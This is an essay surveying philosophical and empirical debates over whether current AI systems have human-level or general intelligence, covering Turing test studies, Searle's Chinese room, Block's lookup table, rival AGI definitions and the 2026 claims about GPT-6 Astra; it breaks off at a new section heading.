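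*First, do NOHARM* (2025) reports a randomised study in which 101 US physicians advised on cases under three conditions: without AI tools, with access to GPT-5.4, or with any resource they liked. They scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI, although some did not use it. An AI system could therefore outperform doctors who have no AI tools but fall short of the same doctors using everything available to them. A hospital deciding whether to let a system advise patients alone should compare it with doctors who have their usual tools, including AI. A researcher testing whether the system can reason from symptoms better than a doctor should remove outside help from both and use cases that neither has seen.

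## Whether performance is enough to show intelligence

Suppose a hospital runs a fair test and finds that a program translates consent forms as well as certified translators do. A philosopher on the hospital's ethics committee accepts the result but says the program is not intelligent, because it understands nothing it translates. Her view does not contradict the hospital's claim that the program has passed a capability threshold, which the test can establish. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether any test of performance could also show that a program is intelligent or understands what it translates.

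In February 2026, four researchers argued in *Nature* that AI already has human-level intelligence. Several critics replied, and most of them objected to inferring intelligence from performance.

### The case that AI is already intelligent

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, answer yes. Their argument has roughly this form:

1. Intelligence is a functional property, so things made of different materials can have it.
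2. People judge one another to be generally intelligent from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head.
3. The same kind of evidence should count for machines.
4. Current language models supply at least as much of this evidence as most people do.
5. Therefore current language models have general intelligence.

Turing and Putnam had already defended versions of the first premise. Chen and colleagues use "general intelligence" to mean ability across many areas, such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning, with strong performance in each. They think any exact cut-off would be arbitrary, so they rely on clear cases, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which lack it however well they calculate.

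Erika Johnson, writing for their university, describes the three tiers of evidence they use.

| Tier | Examples of evidence | Do current models meet it, according to Chen and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing-test level | Basic literacy, adequate conversation | Yes |
| Expert | Gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | Yes |
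| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs | They do not claim this |

Few people have ever met the third tier, so requiring it of machines would hold them to a higher standard than humans. Chen and colleagues answer several other complaints in the same way. For example, language models state falsehoods confidently, but people have false memories and cognitive biases, and nobody concludes from this that people lack general intelligence.

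The tiers are too loose to use as a capability threshold, since "adequate conversation" has no measure or cut-off. The set of tasks also changes. Chen and colleagues start from a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, but later reject the demand for a body as a bias towards humans, pointing out that people would call an alien intelligent if they knew it only by radio. In a comment on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, Daniel Story objected that such an alien might be intelligent but would not meet the original definition if controlling a body is one of those tasks. He is right, though Chen and colleagues could fix this by limiting the definition to non-physical tasks, as Levels of AGI does.

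The blog post *Turing cycles* objects to the question itself. It argues that human-level intelligence is a mix of related abilities, so AI may have it in one sense and lack it in another.

### What the 73% result measured

The best-known evidence for the first tier is a Turing test in which people took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, give the full account of the experiment, whose results first appeared in March 2025. (Benjamin Bergen, the co-author, is not the Leon Bergen who co-wrote the *Nature* article.)

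The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people recruited through Prolific. In each game, an interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and an AI system at the same time for up to five minutes, then had to say which was the person. Everyone played four games as interrogator and four as the human being questioned. A system passed if interrogators did no better than chance at picking out the human, which meant they had to mistake the system for the human in at least about 50% of its games.

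Interrogators who guessed at random would also produce a rate of 50%. To rule out random guessing, Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that picks out keywords and turns the user's sentences into questions. They gave some of the language models only background information about the game and a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. They also told others to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang.

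| AI system | Persona? | Win rate with undergraduates | Win rate with Prolific users | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | No | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Five minutes might be too short to expose a machine, so the researchers ran another 396 games of 15 minutes each. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the researchers used GPT-5 instead. With the persona, GPT-5 won 59% of its games and LLaMa 56%, while ELIZA won 17%. The extra time therefore didn't help interrogators identify the language models.

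The experiment is good evidence that these models can pass for people in short chats with strangers. That is a capability threshold, and an important one for anyone worried about fraud. But the experiment is much weaker evidence of intelligence. GPT-4o without a persona did no better than ELIZA, although it can write essays and computer programs and ELIZA cannot. Giving GPT-4.5 a persona doubled its win rate without improving its reasoning.

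The interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. One of the more reliable signs that a player was human was that they didn't know something. GPT-4.5 was also judged human more often than real people were, which makes no sense if the test measures how human something is. Jones and Bergen explain that interrogators compare each player with their own idea of a person, and a machine can fit that idea better than a person does.

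They reject the idea that the models won by superficial tricks alone, since a model had to seem more human than the real person it competed against. But they suggest that the Turing test may measure humanlikeness and not intelligence directly. Chen and colleagues' case therefore depends much more on their expert tier, where the evidence is solved problems.

### Defining intelligence by its essence

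The philosopher Edward Feser thinks no list of solved problems could be enough. In Catholic World Report's *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, he argues as follows:

1. A definition should state a thing's essence, and not the features that follow from its essence.
2. Abilities in mathematics, language and science follow from intelligence but are not its essence.
3. Something with a different essence can have the same features.
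4. Therefore a system's abilities in these areas do not establish that it is intelligent.

Water is clear and liquid at room temperature because of its chemical composition, which is at least part of its essence. Medieval philosophers called such features "proper accidents". Heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, is also clear and liquid. According to Feser, the essence of intelligence lies in three connected capacities: forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions, and reasoning logically from one proposition to another.

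His objection is about kinds in Aristotle's sense, not a biologist's. Philosophers in the Aristotelian tradition define a kind by naming a wider kind and the feature that distinguishes the narrower one, so they define a human being as a rational animal. A reasoning animal that evolved on Mars would fit that definition but would not belong to *Homo sapiens*, because it would have no human ancestors. Both approaches count a newborn as human, but the Aristotelian does so because the newborn already has a rational nature, which it is still too immature to exercise.

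Feser is defining intelligence, not *Homo sapiens*, so Hull's argument that biological species have no essences does not refute him. Nor is he simply favouring his own species, because he grants that intelligence need not look as it does in people. But his account can't supply a capability threshold, since a newborn could be intelligent in his sense while failing every test.

Defenders of Chen and colleagues can reply that a difference in essence usually shows up somewhere in behaviour. Heavy water, for example, freezes at nearly 4°C, and its ice sinks in ordinary water. Feser compares a loose definition of intelligence to defining gold as "a yellow metal", which would include fool's gold, but a miner can expose fool's gold by weighing or scratching it. Examiners can likewise test whether a system forms concepts and reasons from one proposition to another. Solving an unfamiliar olympiad problem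 is direct evidence of such reasoning.

Feser answers that AI only simulates these capacities. He compares it to stage magic, which could never become real magic, however good the trick, because sleight of hand is the wrong kind of method. The comparison assumes what he needs to prove. Everyone agrees that sleight of hand is not magic, but people disagree about which physical processes can amount to reasoning. A simulated storm makes nothing wet, but a simulated calculator really adds, so Feser needs to give a reason to think that reasoning is like the storm.

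He also objects that the phrase "cognitive tasks" makes the definition circular if "cognitive" just means "requiring intelligence". This is a fair criticism of a definition of intelligence, but a capability threshold avoids the circularity by listing the tasks, which can be scored without defining "cognitive".

### The Chinese room

Feser's reason for calling AI a simulation comes from the philosopher John Searle, who published his Chinese room argument in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook written in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man looks up the shapes of the characters, follows the rules and passes out other characters. To the people outside, the answers look like those of a native speaker. Searle's argument can be put in four steps:

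1. The man does everything that a computer running the program would do.
2. He does not understand Chinese.
3. If running the program were enough to understand Chinese, he would understand it.
4. Therefore running a program is not enough for understanding.

Searle argued that a program works only on syntax, the form of symbols, not on semantics, their meaning. The man can match the character for "hamburger" with other characters for years without learning that it refers to food.

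The most common answer, known as the systems reply, rejects the third step. The man corresponds to the computer's processor, which is only one part of the machine. The man, the rulebook and his notes form a larger system, and that system may understand Chinese even though he does not, just as a person can understand English even though no single brain cell does.

Searle responded that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors. He would then contain the whole system and still understand no Chinese. This assumes that the man would know if something in his head understood Chinese, which a defender of the systems reply can deny. The man's Chinese answers may show detailed knowledge of a subject, yet when someone asks him in English what he was just discussing, he has no idea. That is some reason to treat the memorised program as a separate system that shares his brain.

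The systems reply shows only that the man's ignorance leaves open whether any program understands anything. The distinction between form and meaning faces a similar difficulty, because a brain cell responds to chemicals and voltages, not to what they mean. Unless something beyond the brain explains human understanding, as Feser believes, meaning must somehow arise from parts that have no access to it.

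*Other Bodies, Other Minds*, by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, proposes a stronger version of the Turing test, called the Total Turing Test, in which a robot must match everything people can do with both language and their bodies. The robot would have to connect words to things, for example by picking out a hamburger as well as discussing one. Harnad thinks Searle's argument does not apply to this version, but accepts that no such test can guarantee that a body has a mind.

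### Whether it matters that people built the machine

Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, rejects the third premise of Chen and colleagues, that the same evidence should count for people and machines. His argument is short:

1. Human intelligence is the natural phenomenon from which people get the concept, and no rival explanation of human thinking is available.
2. Engineers designed language models and know their operating principle, which is to predict the next token of text.
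3. That principle is a sufficient explanation of what the models do.
4. Therefore nobody needs to add that the models are intelligent.

The third step is the weakest. "It predicts the next token" describes the task engineers trained a model to do, but it doesn't explain how the model gets the right answer to a new physics problem. Vannacci admits that the models' complexity makes it hard to trace how they produce their outputs. Leon Bergen, who wrote the *Nature* article with three others, told Johnson that researchers "do not understand why we were successful" in building such capable systems.

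Vannacci would accept a machine as generally intelligent only with evidence that its known mechanism could not fully account for its cognitive behaviour. By this standard, a machine that engineers fully understood could never qualify, whatever it did. If neuroscientists one day fully explained the human brain, people would fail the same standard. Vannacci can exempt people because the concept of intelligence started with them, but that would mean judging people and machines by different rules.

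The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a more careful version of the point in the comments at Daily Nous. A shopper can tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree. If she learned that many people had spent years making convincing fake fruit, a glance would no longer be enough. Maudlin argues that people should likewise consider everything they know about where an answer came from, including whether a human gave it without help from a phone.

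Bayes' theorem makes this precise. Let "mimic" mean a system that produces intelligent-looking answers without intelligence. Then:

odds after the test = odds before the test × P(result if intelligent) / P(result if a mimic)

The figures in this example are invented. If an intelligent system would reply fluently 95% of the time and a mimic trained on human writing 90% of the time, a fluent reply multiplies the odds that the system is intelligent by only 1.06. If an intelligent system would solve a certain kind of unfamiliar problem 80% of the time and a mimic only 10%, each success multiplies the odds by 8, and three independent successes multiply them by 512. Someone who started with odds of 1,000 to 1 against the system being intelligent would then put them at about 2 to 1 against.

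Maudlin is right that a machine's origins matter. They affect how likely we should think it is, before any testing, that the machine is intelligent, and how much each test result should change that estimate. But performance is still relevant as long as a mimic would do worse than an intelligent system on some test that people can run.

### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued against the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. He let his opponents assume that they could define "sensibly" without mentioning intelligence, then imagined a machine that would always meet their definition without thinking.

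The machine's programmers choose a maximum length for the conversation, such as an hour. A person can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite. The programmers write out every one in which the machine's side makes sense. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the reply. After each further remark from the judge, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and prints the next reply. The machine always responds sensibly, but it only looks up replies, and the programmers did all the thinking when they wrote them.

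The table would be impossibly large. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the number of strings of 50 words is:

50,000⁵⁰ = 5⁵⁰ × 10²⁰⁰ ≈ 10²³⁵

Saying 50 words aloud takes only about 20 seconds. Most 50-word strings are nonsense, but if just one in 10¹⁰⁰ made sense, 10¹³⁵ would remain, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. The programmers could save space by storing one reply for each thing the judge might type, but they would still need about 10¹¹⁷ entries if the judge typed half of the 50 words.

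Whether the machine's size matters depends on what someone wants to conclude. Block was arguing against a definition, and a definition has to give the right result in imaginary cases too. If "intelligent" meant "able to respond sensibly to anything", the machine would be intelligent in any universe with room for it. As Maudlin notes, it is irrelevant that this universe has no room.

But the size of Block's machine matters when somebody uses performance as evidence about an actual system. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion adjustable numbers, far too few to store more than a tiny fraction of possible conversations. If it responds sensibly to a long series of unexpected remarks, it must work out most of its replies by some more general procedure. Nobody could have built Block's machine, so it gives little reason to doubt the evidence that Chen and colleagues cite.

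A system that uses a general procedure is not necessarily thinking. ELIZA used a very crude one. Maudlin believes that language models, too, are unintelligent systems that give mostly good answers, and that they fit inside the universe. That may be true, but the lookup table example does not establish it, because language models do not look up stored conversations.

Chen and colleagues can also accept Block's conclusion. They call intelligence a functional property, and in Putnam's theory a functional property concerns how a system's internal states lead to one another, as well as what the system does. A lookup table can therefore produce the right outputs without having the right internal organisation. Block claims only that some mechanisms, such as the table, rule out intelligence. He doesn't require a machine to think as humans do. He imagines Martians who talk, trade and make films as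 people do but have very different psychological mechanisms, and says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to call them unintelligent.

### Which objections predict failure

The objections differ a great deal in what they imply about performance on new tasks. The hospital in the opening example needs to consider only those that give it reason to expect bad translations from the program next month.

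| Objection | What it implies about performance on new tasks |
|---|---|
| Searle: programs handle form, not meaning | No failure, since the room answers as well as a native speaker |
| Block: a lookup table could converse | No failure within the chosen length of conversation; the table has no entries beyond it |
| Vannacci: a known mechanism explains the output | No particular failure |
| Feser: AI has the features of intelligence without its essence | Mistakes where words and meanings come apart, though more data can reduce them |
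| Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus: success on tests is not generality | Worse performance when the task changes even modestly |

Searle, Block and Vannacci could all be right even if the program translated perfectly. Feser's argument from essence has no consequences for performance either. He predicts that AI will sometimes make mistakes because the same word can express different concepts, but he adds that fixing those mistakes would only make the simulation more convincing. A buyer who needs good translations would be satisfied with such a simulation.

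The last objection comes from Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in *Nature*, argues that general intelligence has always meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations. Standard tests measure narrow skills, and developers increasingly train systems on the tests themselves or on very similar material. A high score may therefore reflect familiarity with the test, in which case the system will do worse when real work differs from it. If they are right, a system could pass a threshold without having the ability it was supposed to measure.

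One example is a 2025 study of AI in medicine. Models still answered correctly after researchers removed key information from the questions, which suggests that the models had not been relying on it. Other small changes made their answers unstable. A hospital that saw only the original scores would have expected the models to be more dependable than they were.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. The two often reached the same verdict, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or decline to judge, while the models still answered confidently. The researchers take this as a sign that similar behaviour can hide different processes. But answering confidently on poor evidence is itself a difference in behaviour, which an examiner could measure by including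 questions with no good answer and giving credit for declining to answer. The result is therefore a reason to improve functional criteria rather than abandon them.

Their economic evidence is less persuasive. They cite 2023 estimates that the best systems then could reliably do only a small share of the tasks in a typical occupation, but Chen and colleagues were writing about much newer systems. They also cite a finding that only a minority of firms report worthwhile returns from AI, but slow adoption could explain that as easily as lack of ability.

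Results on unfamiliar tasks since then have been mixed. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at ARC-AGI-3's games, which come without instructions, and this counts against a general claim that such systems fail whenever a task is new. Claude Opus 5 made much smaller gains on the private Witness games, which fits the critics' prediction. The prediction therefore has to be checked for each system and each kind of work. The hospital could have its translators write new consent forms for recently introduced treatments, then compare the program's results on those with its results on the old forms.

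Quattrociocchi and colleagues object that current models lack lasting goals of their own and depend on people to set tasks and correct mistakes. Chen and colleagues reply, in a passage quoted by a commenter at Daily Nous, that intelligence does not require autonomy. They argue that if the Oracle of Delphi had answered every question accurately, it would have been intelligent even if it never started anything itself. This is a reasonable reply about intelligence, but the definition in OpenAI's Charter requires "highly autonomous systems", so an oracle that waited for questions would not meet it, however intelligent it was.

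## Whether "human-level" names a single threshold

Whether an AI system counts as human-level often depends on the definition used, as with an oracle that only answers questions. Some critics conclude that there is no threshold, while others think there are many and that calling them all "human-level" hides the differences.

### People are specialists too

In *Human ≠ AGI*, Yampolskiy (2020) imagines a company that invites a customer to try its new human-level AI. The customer asks it to multiply 317 by 913 and to memorise a phone number, and it fails at both. The company explains that most people can't do these things, so its AI can't either.

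The story separates two properties that people often treat as one, being as able as a human and being general. Yampolskiy argues that humans have only the first:

1. An agent is general only if it can learn anything that another agent can learn.
2. Machines have learned to do things that no unaided person can, such as recovering a password from the sound of typing or telling from an image of the retina whether someone smokes.
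3. Therefore humans are not general.

He concludes that a truly general AI would already be superintelligent, so AGI and human-level AI are different targets.

LeCun holds a similar view, and Yampolskiy quotes his example of a task no human could learn. In the example, a surgeon cuts the million or so nerve fibres that run from one eye to the brain and reconnects them in a random but fixed order. The brain would receive the same information, but neighbouring fibres would no longer carry neighbouring parts of the picture. LeCun is sure that the patient would never see as well as other people, even if the operation took place in infancy. A simple neural network that connects every input to every unit would learn equally well from the original or the scrambled order, because its design doesn't depend on which inputs are neighbours.

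When LeCun repeated his claim in late 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent. But he argued that a general system could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that human brains come close to this. The disagreement is partly about what counts as learning, since LeCun means what a mind can learn in practice and Hassabis means what it could learn in principle. With unlimited time and paper, LeCun's patient could work out the scrambled order by calculation, but she still couldn't catch a ball. A threshold with a time limit therefore needs LeCun's sense, though Hassabis's can be used for claims about what minds could ever do.

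Yampolskiy's first premise is also stricter than the ordinary meaning of "general". A general hospital treats many kinds of illness without treating all of them. By his standard nothing yet known is general because, as he himself points out, some animals can do things people cannot.

LeCun's argument counts against using "AGI" and "human-level" as synonyms, but not against a human-level threshold, and he says there may be such a thing as human-level AI. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser also separates generality from level of ability, using the examples of a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were barely articulate but general. Ben Goertzel, an early champion of AGI, told Musser that the human level is "an arbitrary point", because there is no reason to think people are the pinnacle of intelligence.

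### Generality relative to a set of tasks

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, tries to prove mathematically that nothing is an AGI in itself. He treats AGI as a relation between a system and four other things:

AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B)

Here A is the system, T is a set of possible tasks, and μ gives the probability of each one. Π scores the system's performance on a task, normally from 0 to 1. B is the system's budget of computing power, memory, practice, time and tools.

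To count as an AGI, the system has to meet nine requirements. It must succeed across the tasks, adapt to new ones, transfer what it learns, combine its skills and cope with small changes. It must also pursue goals by itself, benefit from tools, judge its own chances of success and obey constraints. Majumdar states the requirement of breadth as follows, for tasks drawn at random from μ:

P(Π ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ

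If the pass mark θ is 0.7 and the tolerated failure rate δ is 5%, the system must score at least 0.7 on at least 95% of the tasks it is likely to meet.

Majumdar's central result is that the same system can be an AGI under one distribution of tasks and not under another. To prove it, he picks one task the system does well and one it does badly, and treats each as a whole distribution. This shows that breadth can change with the tasks. But to be an AGI on the first distribution, the system also has to meet the other eight requirements, and he doesn't show that the system benefits from earlier practice or from tools.

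Because tools must raise the system's average score by a fixed amount, a nearly perfect system could fail to qualify as an AGI. If that amount is 0.1 and the system averages 0.95 without tools, it would need 1.05 with them, which is impossible when the maximum is 1.

Majumdar also claims that an "arbitrarily small" change in the distribution can take away a system's AGI status, but his proof requires a change larger than the allowed failure rate. Suppose the system fails 1% of tasks and the definition allows 5%. If the mix of tasks shifts by less than four percentage points, the failure rate cannot rise above 5%, so the system still has the required breadth. Only a system already at the limit is as fragile as he says. His robustness theorem has a similar mistake. He concludes that a system fails if a change makes it worse at any share of the tasks, however small, but this follows only if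 the allowed share is zero.

Majumdar's last main result is that no computer program can certify AGI. It relies on Rice's theorem, by which no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given property of behaviour (unless all programs have the property or none do). The theorem applies to programs that may run for ever, but Majumdar's systems have limited budgets, so an examiner can run one until its budget is gone and see what it did. The examiner also doesn't need a method that works for every conceivable program. A system that failed 5% of tasks would have a 0.6% chance of passing 100 randomly chosen tasks in a row, so passing all 100 is good evidence that the particular system being tested fails less often than that.

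Even with these corrections, "human-level" remains relative, as the travel company and the hospital found when they tested the same translation program. Majumdar concludes that forecasts of when AGI will arrive are "category errors" unless they specify the tasks and the method of evaluation. This criticism is fair for many public predictions, but it doesn't apply to Metaculus's questions, which specify the tests a system must pass. *What Russell's Paradox Can Tell Us*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares the problem to a similar one in mathematics. Mathematicians avoided paradoxes about sets by selecting members from a set they had already defined. The post suggests that people discussing AI should likewise start from a defined set of tasks, such as knowledge work, and then ask which of them a machine can do.

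### The moment of parity

The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Yampolskiy quotes, pictured human abilities as a landscape, with arithmetic and memorising in the lowlands, chess and proving theorems in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. He compared the improvement of computers to a slowly rising flood. When the water reaches the highest peak, the lowlands will be deep underwater. A machine that equals people at what they do best will therefore be much better than them at most other things, and may never have been their equal overall.

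The table illustrates the argument with invented figures. Each figure is the amount of sound work a machine does in an hour, as a multiple of a person's output, and all the figures double every two years.

| Year | Arithmetic | Translation | Plumbing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/64 |
| 2026 | 8 | 1 | 1/8 |
| 2032 | 64 | 8 | 1 |

The machine never equals a person at all three abilities in the same year. It still reaches human level in at least one ability in 2020, on average (using the geometric mean) in 2026, and in all three in 2032. The argument rules out a moment of general equality, but a threshold of "at least as good as a person" doesn't require one. A growing girl can likewise overtake her father in height, strength and running speed without equaling him in all three on the same day.

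The model also makes the differences between machine and human abilities too large. Some abilities have a ceiling, so a machine and a person who both read clear print without mistakes will remain equal at that task. Language models learn largely from human writing, which may keep some of their abilities close to the human range.

How much the choice of definition matters depends on how far apart the dates are when AI would meet each one. Toner, in *The term AGI is almost useless*, explains that the differences between definitions of AGI might not have mattered much if AI had progressed smoothly, for example from a mouse's level to a chimpanzee's and then a human's, but progress has been jagged. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, considers a definition that requires employers to prefer an AI to a human for almost any job. He says that AI has clearly not met it, although AI is already superhuman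 in some ways. An opinion piece in the Taipei Times (2025) suggests that a language model might one day match people at almost every individual cognitive task and still be useless in an office.

As a warning, "human-level at everything" is likely to come late. Yampolskiy notes that an AI can be dangerous without being general, because superiority in a few strategic areas is enough. In the invented example, a government worried about mistranslated military orders would have had reason to act six years before the machine could fix a tap.

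### Whose tasks count

In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight", according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* Few people would choose the same list today, and any such list reflects its author's opinion about which human abilities matter.

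Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, trace this to the word "intelligence", which they call a thick concept. A thick concept describes something and evaluates it at once. Calling someone healthy, for example, describes her body and also says that its condition is good. They conclude that nobody can define human-level intelligence without deciding which kinds of behaviour are desirable.

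Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find such decisions throughout the definitions of AGI. OpenAI's Charter counts only economically valuable work, which treats other work as less important. Another proposal requires a machine to turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. Levels of AGI rejects money as the only measure but leaves out physical tasks, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that it gives no reason for leaving them out. The coffee test, by contrast, requires a body. Their point also applies to the word "most" in the Charter, because choosing whether to measure it by wages or by number of workers is partly a judgement about whose work counts.

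A larger group drew a practical conclusion. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that researchers should give up AGI as the aim of their field. They describe six traps that they think talk of AGI makes worse:

- People use one word and wrongly assume that they share a goal.
- Vague concepts lead to experiments that nobody can refute.
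- Researchers present political and ethical choices as technical ones.
- Money, fashion or luck determines which goals the field adopts.
- Developers rely on a system's "generality" to put off deciding what it is for.
- The people affected, and experts from other fields, have no say.

They want to replace AGI with many specific goals, chosen with the help of more communities and disciplines. They consider the reply that AGI needs a better definition, and grant that Levels of AGI avoids the false appearance of agreement. But they think the words "intelligence" and "general" raise expectations so high that even a careful definition would add to the hype. They also argue that a single unifying goal would conflict with pursuing many.

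Their examples show that these problems exist, but not how much of the trouble comes from pursuing AGI. Researchers chase high scores on narrow benchmarks too. The proposal is about what researchers should aim for, so somebody could accept all of it and still need a threshold to forecast unemployment or write a contract. Their demand for specific goals favours thresholds with stated tasks and cut-offs.

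Even when a threshold rests on values, whether a system meets it can be a matter of fact, as in the hospital's translation test. But the critics are right that no neutral fact makes one threshold *the* human level. It is therefore reasonable to ask who chose the threshold and what they stood to gain, a question that becomes urgent when a company can certify its own success.

### A blurred boundary

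Defenders of the term can accept much of this and reply that words with blurred boundaries are still useful. Nobody can say how many hairs a man must lose to become bald, but some men are clearly bald and others clearly aren't. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, compares reaching human-level AI to driving to the Bay Area. A driver leaving Los Angeles knows she hasn't arrived, and in Oakland she knows she has. She and a passenger might disagree about whether the towns on the southern edge count, but the Bay Area would still be a real destination.

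*Disagreement on AGI Suggests It’s Near*, a LessWrong post, contains a similar story about travellers going to New York for a holiday. From far away, they all agree on the direction. As they get closer, they have to decide whether they meant the state or the city, then which theatre and which seats. The post argues that because people now disagree so widely about whether AGI exists, it must be close.

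The philosophy of vagueness provides one way to make this defence precise. A system is clearly human-level if it meets every reasonable definition of "human-level", clearly not if it meets none, and a borderline case otherwise. A pocket calculator meets none, while a machine that did every task better and more cheaply than human workers would meet nearly all of them.

The New York story also shows a weakness in the defence. New York State and New York City are different places that share a name, and better maps wouldn't settle which one a traveller meant. Definitions of human-level AI often differ in the same way. One requires a body and another doesn't, so they describe different destinations rather than different edges of the same one. A commenter on *Disagreement on AGI Suggests It's Near* says similarly that differences in what people mean stay hidden until some of their definitions are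 met.

The borderline region may also be very wide. AI Impacts' latest survey described machines being able to do all human work in two ways, and the dates by which respondents gave each a 50% chance were 56 years apart. If definitions differ that much, people could start disagreeing about whether AGI has arrived decades before a machine meets the strictest definition, so their disagreement is weak evidence that AGI in any demanding sense is near. Publicity and money can also increase disagreement. Musser notes that AI researchers moved the boundary between people and machines after chess, Go and the first chatbots.

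A vague threshold is good enough for planning a research programme, but a duty that begins on a particular day needs a precise one. AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* argues that AGI marks no sudden change in what AI systems are or do, so a company's declaration that it has built one should have no consequences for policy or safety. This is persuasive about bare declarations but less so about a specific ability, such as helping someone make a pathogen, because a government might well need to act once a system could do that.

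### The claims of September 2026

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said that people would probably date the creation of AGI to "about this time" and perhaps to this model, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Three days later, Jensen Huang wrote on X that AGI had arrived. Huang had a commercial interest in the claim because he is chief executive of Nvidia, which makes the chips that trained Astra. Brockman shared Huang's post and wrote that the AGI era was beginning "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one", according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026).

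AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. The society, an organisation of AGI researchers, compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed. It could cite only earlier GPT models for the Turing test and for the Lovelace Test, which a machine passes by creating something that its designers cannot explain from the way they built the machine.

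Others applied their own definitions. *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester, judged that Astra had entered the first of Forrester's four stages of AGI. The AI researcher Gary Marcus used a list of ten varied tasks that he had drawn up with Miles Brundage. The two had agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. Marcus thought Astra might manage one or two, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026). Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* compared Astra with OpenAI's own Charter.

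The table combines these assessments with definitions from earlier sections.

| Definition or test | Does Astra meet it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended tasks through language (Blaise Agüera y Arcas) | Yes | He thinks the language models of 2023 already did |
| Forrester's "competent AGI" | Yes, according to Forrester | Its first stage covers work in one domain under close supervision |
| Human baseline on ARC-AGI-3 | Depends on the harness | 99.9% if it keeps its reasoning between moves, 62.7% if not |
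| Eight of Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks | No, according to Marcus | His estimate is one or two |
| Coffee test | Not by itself | Astra is software and would need a robot |
| OpenAI's Charter | Not shown | 59.3% on a test of office tasks and 41.4% on one of multi-step workflows, with no human results to compare |
| Turing test and Lovelace Test | No direct evidence | AGI Society cites earlier GPT models |
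| 100% on the ten cognitive domains | Unknown | By August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website had totals only for GPT-4 and GPT-5 |

The positive verdicts come from lenient or narrow definitions. A system that works in one domain under close supervision is hardly general in the usual sense, even if Forrester calls it general. Marcus's negative verdict should also be read with some caution, because he has long criticized claims like Huang's and graded the system against his own list.

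OpenAI's Charter is the most relevant standard for Brockman, since it is his company's definition. A score of 41.4% on multi-step workflows is hard to reconcile with outperforming people at most paid work, although nobody can be sure without human results on the same workflows. Business Standard notes that OpenAI did not formally claim in its launch materials to have built AGI.

The AGI Society raises a problem about which system is being judged. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra then helped to formalise and check it. The discovery is evidence of what OpenAI's systems can do together, but it should not be credited to Astra. A threshold that requires one system to have all the abilities rules out combining the abilities of several systems in this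 way.

Later assessments did not settle on a verdict. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, said in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* (2026) that the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test for it. Goertzel told Musser that Astra only did faster what he could do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, said that a truly intelligent system would learn from far less data than today's models need. After OpenAI shelved the successor GPT-6.1 Astra, Live Science repeated ARC Prize's warning that its games cannot prove AGI.

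Astra is a borderline case by the vagueness defence's own test, because it meets some definitions and not others. Huang's statement was therefore neither clearly true nor clearly false. He could have made a checkable claim by naming a test and its conditions, such as ARC-AGI-3 with a particular harness.

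## Capability thresholds in AI companies' safety rules

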